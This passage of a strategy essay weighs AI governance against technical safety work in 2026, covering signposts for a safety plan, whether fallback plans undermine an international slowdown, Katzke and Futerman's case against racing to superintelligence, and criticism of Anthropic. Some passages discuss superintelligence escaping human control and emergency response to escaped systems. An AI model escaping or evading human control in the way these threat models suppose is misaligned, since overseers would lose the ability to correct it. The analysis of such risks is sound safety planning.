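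The government responded on 29 September, when President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord. It is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding. Amodei credits the accord with recommending something like embedded evaluators, and credits the White House with steps towards a hotline to China for reporting AI incidents.

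On 30 November Amodei outlined possible legislation that would include risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators, and speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. It would also govern the pace of frontier AI development. The proposals met a "chilly reception outside Anthropic", according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026).

### Would it have been a mistake to give up on governance in April?

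Someone who gave up in April might have predicted any of three things. The first is that no company would pause alone for long because of a promise, and nothing since then contradicts it. OpenAI's stops in 2026 were short and followed specific incidents. The second is that the US government would not force companies to slow down. That had also held by early December, since the accord is voluntary and Congress had only an outline of a law.

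The third prediction, that further work on governance would achieve nothing, looks much less accurate. Within eight months, company leaders had asked for limits on their own industry, and outside evaluators had begun working inside Anthropic, so someone had to decide what the evaluators could access. People who understood audits, verification and legislation had more work to do than in April.

A planner shouldn't exaggerate the change. Suppose that in April someone put the chance of a timely, binding American limit at 5%. If the events from July to November were twice as likely if such a limit was coming as if it wasn't, the estimate should rise to about 9.5%. Even that may be too high, because executives risk little by supporting limits and Congress shows no sign of passing them. If AI research is automated in 2027, a law that takes effect in 2028 may come too late for the most important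 decisions.

So it was reasonable in April to stop relying on voluntary promises and to move some people from governance to technical work, but it would have been a mistake to treat all of governance as one failed project. Two of the main reasons governance later became more promising, faster automation of AI research and the attack on Hugging Face, also made the technical outlook worse. This is an argument for keeping some people in both governance and technical work.

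### What people could have watched for in 2024

The plan's first assumption combined several claims, some of which failed, at different times. Companies did adopt conditional commitments, and some governments turned part of them into law, but the promise to pause unilaterally disappeared. The second assumption, that researchers need AI's help, still looks sound. The third held until at least the spring of 2026 and is now doubtful for the strongest models. Anthropic's experiment with automated researchers supports the fourth for problems people can already measure, but nobody knows whether it holds for other problems.

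People could have used the method RAND developed for the US Army to list the plan's assumptions and set a signpost for each.

| What the plan relied on | Possible signpost in 2024 | When it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Companies will pause even if rivals don't | A company allows itself to lower safeguards because of a rival | October 2024 |
| Washington will support safety measures | A new administration revokes the existing ones | 2025 |
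| There is enough time for all three steps | The length of tasks AI can complete grows exponentially | March 2025 |
| Thresholds will persuade others to act | A developer can't tell whether its model has crossed one | February 2026 at the latest |
| Ambitious research will pay off | A programme misses a result that its researchers had promised by a set date | Unknown, because the plan set no dates |
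| Safety research stays independent | One company employs most of the field's talent | By April 2026, on the author's estimate |

Three of the six signposts appeared by the end of 2025, before Anthropic dropped its promise. The earliest, the wider exception of October 2024, would have been the most useful. If people had treated it as a warning, they could have moved effort from company promises to rules that bind every developer about two years before Amodei published his outline of a law.

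The table was made with hindsight, and one made in 2024 would have included signposts that never appeared. The October 2024 change was also ambiguous. Anthropic said that if it used the exception, it would invest heavily in persuading the US government to act, so an optimist could have read the exception as a route to regulation. To address this ambiguity, planners could have asked Anthropic, and the companies that copied its policy, under what conditions they would still pause if a rival did not, and even a vague answer would have been informative.

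The row on research shows why delay is hard to distinguish from failure. Interpretability researchers could say in both 2024 and 2026 that they needed more time, and nobody had agreed beforehand how much would be too much. A review date would have forced funders to decide again whether to continue, though it would not have settled whether the work was promising.

People also need signposts for good news. A group that left governance in April could have agreed then to reconsider if the heads of two leading developers publicly asked for limits on their own companies. That happened in September, when Altman and Musk welcomed Amodei's call. Before moving everyone back, the group could have sent a few people to find out whether the companies would support a specific bill.

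## Whether preparing a fallback weakens the preferred strategy

People who hope for an international slowdown sometimes object when their colleagues prepare for its failure. The objection combines four claims:

- A fallback takes people and money that the slowdown needs.
- People who have something to fall back on try less hard.
- Preparations for failure suggest that failure is acceptable, which weakens campaigners and negotiators.
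- Some preparations directly cause the failure they are meant for.

A fallback can do some of this harm and still be worth having. In the earlier example with two worlds, a treaty had a 20% probability and led to a good outcome 85% of the time, while a race led to one 40% of the time, so the overall chance of a good outcome was 49%. If fallback work raises the race's success rate to 45% and the treaty stays equally likely, the overall chance rises to 53%. The work would do harm on balance only if it cut the treaty's probability from 20% to below 10%. But if it raises the race's success rate to just 41%, it does harm on balance once the treaty's probability falls below about 18%, so a weak fallback is worth having only if it barely reduces the chance of a treaty.

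Any work uses people and money that could go to the preferred strategy, so what matters is how much the same people would achieve elsewhere. Suppose twenty more people would raise the treaty's probability from 20% to 25%, bringing the overall chance of success to 51.25%. They would do as much good working on the fallback if they raised the chance of success in a race from 40% to 42.8%. Many people also can't switch easily between the two. A researcher who studies the internal workings of models may add little to a diplomatic campaign, whereas a donor's money can go to either.

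### Do backup plans reduce effort?

The best-known evidence is Shin and Milkman's *How backup plans can harm goal pursuit* (2016). They ran four experiments in which people unscrambled sentences and could earn a small reward for doing well. Before starting, one group thought about what they could do if they didn't earn the reward. The last column of the table shows the gap between the groups in standard deviations, calculated from the published means and standard deviations.

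| Participants | Reward | Backup plan | Sentences solved with a backup plan | Sentences solved without one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160, university | Free snack | Other ways to find free food on campus | 4.21 | 4.48 | 0.32 |
| 119, online | Skipping a five-minute study | Other ways to save five minutes | 6.67 | 7.23 | 0.56 |
| 368, online | Skipping a five-minute study | Other ways to save five minutes | 6.80 | 7.14 | 0.28 |
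| 134, university | $1 | Other ways to save a dollar | 2.38 | 3.32 | 0.46 |

Each online experiment had a third group. In one experiment, this group read about easy ways to save five minutes but made no plan, and in the other it brainstormed ways to spend five spare minutes. Both groups did about as well as people who had done neither, so the reminder and the extra mental work don't explain the drop.

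Shin and Milkman think a backup plan makes people want the original goal less. In the last experiment, people with a backup plan reported less desire for the dollar, and this accounted for roughly a quarter of the gap. However, they reported it after the task, so some may have played down their desire because they had done badly.

All four results were statistically significant, though the first was barely so. Even if the true effects were as large as the measured ones, four experiments of these sizes would all reach significance only about 15% of the time. The real effect may therefore be smaller than the one shown in the table.

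*First Evidence for “The Backup Plan Paradox”*, by Napolitano and Freund, reports two near-replications with different tasks. In a simulated negotiation with 204 people, those with a second set of arguments in reserve chose 4.42 correct statements out of seven, compared with 4.66 for those without. In the other experiment, 160 people threw table tennis balls into a bucket, and those who could switch to tennis balls hit the target 3.17 times out of ten, compared with 3.49 for the rest. Both differences were 0.16 standard deviations, and neither was significant. An experiment would need about 1,200 people to detect an effect that small reliably, so the results are consistent with either a small harm or none.

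People who switched to their backup did worse than those who had one but didn't use it (3.93 versus 5.10 in the negotiation, and 2.84 versus 3.85 with the tennis balls). Some probably switched because they were already struggling. But in the negotiation, people who thought highly of their backup were more likely to switch even after Napolitano and Freund accounted for their previous answer. People who had practised more with the tennis balls also switched more often. People who have invested in a fallback may therefore be tempted to abandon the main plan too early, which is another reason to agree on signposts in advance.

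Putting in less effort when a fallback exists can also be reasonable. *Do Resit Exams Promote Lower Investments of Study Time?* found that people planned to study less for a fictional exam if they could retake it. The study treats this as a rational attempt to pass with as little work as possible. *Controlling the Resit Effect by Means of Investment Depreciation* likewise bases its model on the expected value of different study strategies and doesn't assume that students want to pass any less. In the two-world example, the fallback still fails more than half the time. It reduces the treaty's advantage over a race from 45 percentage points to 40, which weakens the reason to work for the treaty by only about 11%.

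These experiments are a poor guide to a career spent on a treaty because Shin and Milkman used short tasks that depended on individual effort. They expect backup plans to do less harm where success depends on luck or other factors outside a person's control. They also suggest that a backup plan made by someone else may do less damage, although a more detailed plan might do more. The AI safety community can therefore have separate teams work on the treaty and the fallback, so that the treaty team knows a fallback exists but doesn't work on it.

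### Does a fallback make failure look acceptable?

Climate researchers have faced a similar objection for years. Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space, for example with particles in the upper atmosphere. Critics fear that people who learn about it will lose interest in cutting emissions.

The news could also have the opposite effect. If scientists are considering such a drastic measure, people may conclude that climate change is worse than they thought and do more about it. Their reaction may depend on how researchers describe the technology. People have less reason to accept higher fuel prices if they hear that it would solve most of the problem than if they hear that it would only gain time and carries risks of its own.

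This suggests that AI safety researchers should describe a fallback as partial and risky. People have little reason to relax if an emergency team says it could stop some escaped systems but probably not the most capable ones.

But a careful description may not be enough if the audience has a stake in the answer. An AI company that wants to release a model has a strong interest in believing that monitoring and emergency plans make the release safe, and a government that wants to avoid a burdensome treaty has a similar reason to be optimistic about alignment research. A misleading signal is probably most dangerous when the people who receive it want a reason to continue.

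### When it helps to give up an option

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that negotiators can gain by limiting their own choices. Suppose defenders with a bridge behind them lose 5 points if they retreat across it and 10 if they fight. An attacker gains 5 if they retreat and loses 10 if they fight. With the bridge intact, the defenders will retreat, so the attacker advances. If they burn the bridge, they have to fight, and an attacker that knows this stays away. If the attacker doesn't know, it advances anyway and both sides lose 10.

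Giving up an option helps only if the other side notices, believes the decision is final and can still change its own behaviour. Plan A's promise to destroy new data centres if the deal collapses could meet these conditions, because each government would give up hardware it could otherwise use to race. If inspectors can confirm the destruction, neither side gains much by breaking the deal.

Cancelling an emergency response programme would remove protection without making the preferred strategy more likely to succeed. If safety researchers had no plan for escaped AI systems, that would not persuade any government to sign a treaty or make the systems easier to control.

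Anthropic's former promise to pause shows how hard it is to give up an option convincingly. The company wrote the promise, widened its exceptions and eventually dropped it, so rivals never had good reason to believe the company couldn't continue.

Governments have the same problem on a larger scale. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, describe a public statement as a weak commitment, because a country that breaks it loses little more than credibility. They doubt that any realistic promise between states could hold if the states' survival were at stake. With verification, a country could still break the agreement, but it would expect its rival to notice and do the same.

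### Racing as a fallback

Racing is the fallback most likely to cause the failure it prepares for. A government that expects talks to fail may try to build superintelligence first, and its rival may then leave the talks because of that effort. Katzke and Futerman argue that the usual reasons for such a project are also reasons to avoid it. They start from two assumptions that people who favour a race already make:

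1. The first country to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage. This would require a sudden leap in capability, because rivals could keep up with gradual progress. The AI would also have to defeat other countries' nuclear deterrents.
2. Governments act rationally, put their own survival first and understand what superintelligence could do. A government that didn't understand this would have no reason to race.

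If both assumptions are true, a country that is falling behind faces a threat to its existence. It might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons against the leader's data centres before the project is finished, and hope to keep the war limited. It might also steal the leader's research. Better security would make theft harder, but that could make an attack more attractive.

Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the leader might escape this danger and find a problem with each. If its rivals did not understand what superintelligence could do, there would be no race to win. The leader could work in secret, but a project of this size would be hard to hide. If its rivals thought they could still win, the race would be so close that the leader would have no time to spare for safety.

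The project could also lose control of its own AI. By assumption, the system could defeat the world's strongest armies, so losing control of it would be catastrophic. It would have to improve very quickly to give one country a decisive lead, so researchers would have little time to adapt their safety methods. Competition would push them to spend even that time on capabilities.

Even if the AI stays under control, the few people who direct it would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies. An American project meant to protect democracy could make a coup at home much easier.

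Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their illustrative scores, both countries get 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If the rival holds back with probability *q*, the expected score is 10*q* for holding back and 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*, for racing. Holding back is therefore better if *q* is above 1/9, or about 11%, so verification can support an agreement even if it is far from perfect.

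That threshold depends heavily on the value of winning alone. If that value were 9 instead of 2, each country would hold back only if it were more than 50% confident that the other would too. If the value were above 10, each would race regardless of what it expected the other to do, which is the prisoner's dilemma that many supporters of a race have in mind. People who think alignment is easy, or that a rival would never start a war, will give winning a higher value and may reasonably reach a different conclusion.

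Katzke and Futerman describe a situation in which a government would race even though it knew the danger. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. If it considers those outcomes equally bad, it will prefer to build. But this comparison leaves out the risk of war. If the American project also had a 15% chance of starting an equally disastrous war, its total risk would be 23.5%, and holding back would be better. A treaty that reduced the chance of a Chinese project below 10% would also make holding back better, even without any risk of war.

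The argument is weaker when applied to people who race for other reasons. Companies want revenue, and a government may want a general technological lead, though Katzke and Futerman accept that seeking one doesn't have to include a race to superintelligence. Their expectation that inspectors could tell a superintelligence project apart from most civilian AI also now looks too optimistic. By late 2026, companies that sold AI to the public were also using AI to help build its successors. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that better algorithms could make superintelligence projects harder to find.

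### If no agreement comes

Supporters of a race can reply that, without an agreement, it would be better for a careful developer to lead than a reckless one. Katzke and Futerman answer that the race is so dangerous that rational governments have good reason to agree. That is a reason to work on an agreement, but not a plan for what to do after talks have failed. In their own model, a country whose rival is certain to race does better by racing (a payoff of 1) than by holding back (0).

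A lead may take years to build, so a government that waits for the talks to fail may be too late. But starting early can make the talks fail. Suppose winning alone is worth 9, so each country will hold back only if it is more than 50% confident that the other will too, and both are 60% confident. If one starts a project as insurance and the other's confidence falls to 40%, the other will start racing too, and the first can then cite its rival's project as proof that it needed the insurance.

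The same dispute among companies centres on Anthropic. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that seven former OpenAI employees founded the company in 2021, mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders weren't taking safety seriously enough. Most of the early staff came from the AI safety community. In a passage quoted by the forum commenter kouteiheika, Anthropic calls its position "a calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming regardless, it wants developers who focus on safety to be at the frontier. A spokesperson told Nolan that Anthropic wants "a race to the top on safety", in which companies compete to be careful.

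On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which declares that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". It accuses Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control, and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. It also says the company has weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for regulation that serves its own interests. The announcement of the statement, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (Center for AI Safety, 2026), also accuses Anthropic of presenting self-improvement to investors as a core advantage, according to *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026).

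*Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November. The signatories include Nate Soares, who fears that misaligned AI will kill everyone, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. People with such different aims are unlikely to object to Anthropic for the same reasons, so the number of signatures is weak evidence for any particular charge.

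The statement also does not settle whether the world would be safer if Anthropic withdrew. A company can be unsafe and still be safer than whoever would replace it. Mowshowitz similarly writes that a company can be the best available option and still not be good enough.

Some evidence supports a race to the top. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that OpenAI had taken the lead in risk assessment, partly because it had broadened its tests, so leading companies seem to improve on some of the measures they are judged on. But the pressure doesn't reach every company, since xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral received failing grades. The index also lists Anthropic among the companies that gradually reversed their bans on military uses.

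Other evidence suggests that competition is outweighing safety. Jacob Coxon, who spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September. Fortune (2026) reported Coxon's view that both companies care more about beating each other and foreign competitors than about safety. This is one person's judgement, though an insider's.

On the numbers used at the start, a careful leader that raised the race's success rate from 40% to 45% would be worth having unless its participation cut the chance of a treaty by more than half. If it raised the success rate by only one point, lowering the chance of a treaty by about two points would cancel the benefit. Neither Anthropic nor its critics has shown which case is more accurate. Anthropic also has a financial interest in believing that no agreement is coming. Its share sale raised more than $81 billion, according to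 Hiscott and Hendrycks, and a halt would threaten the growth its investors paid for.

Anthropic supports limits that apply to all developers. In June it called for an option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, and Amodei joined the later calls for a slower pace. Anthropic could make this support more convincing with a conditional commitment of the kind Katzke and Futerman describe, promising to stop if its main rivals verifiably stopped and letting an outside body decide whether they had. If no agreement came, Anthropic would give up nothing by having made the promise. Under its current policy, it promises delays only in narrower circumstances.

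### Sorting fallback work

Planners can ask whether each project would help the preferred strategy, compete with it or leave it unaffected. The answers depend on the strategy, which in this table is a verified international slowdown.

| Work | Usual effect on a slowdown | What could change the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Incident response | Leaves it untouched | Public reports of incidents could build support for a slowdown; companies could also use response plans to justify riskier releases |
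| Alignment research | Helps, because a slowdown is more useful if researchers know how to use the time | It competes if it requires ever stronger models or mainly makes them more profitable |
| Verification research | Helps | It could expose military or commercial secrets, which would make governments less willing to accept inspections |
| Building a lead | Competes | A rival that is losing may be more willing to sign; it may also race harder or attack |

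Work that helps the slowdown should usually come first because it is valuable whether or not the slowdown happens. This includes verification research, even when people fund it as a fallback for governments that change their minds in the middle of a race. Incident response can be judged mainly by what it would achieve if the slowdown failed, as long as the response team doesn't have to approve releases or promote the company's products.

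Alignment projects differ in how much they speed up the AI race, so each has to be judged separately. A team that studies deception in existing models doesn't speed up the race much, but a team that needs its company to train the world's most capable model has to weigh the effects of that training, including how rivals respond, against the project's benefits.

Building a lead needs the strongest justification, but some ways of building one do less harm than others. A company can extend its lead by training faster, which puts pressure on everyone else, or by preventing rivals from stealing its models and methods. Better security doesn't speed up frontier development, and it also protects the models during a slowdown. However, Katzke and Futerman warn that a rival unable to steal the technology may be more tempted to attack. Planners who want a lead as insurance should still start with security,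 and fund faster training only if they can explain why it wouldn't destroy the agreement they would prefer.
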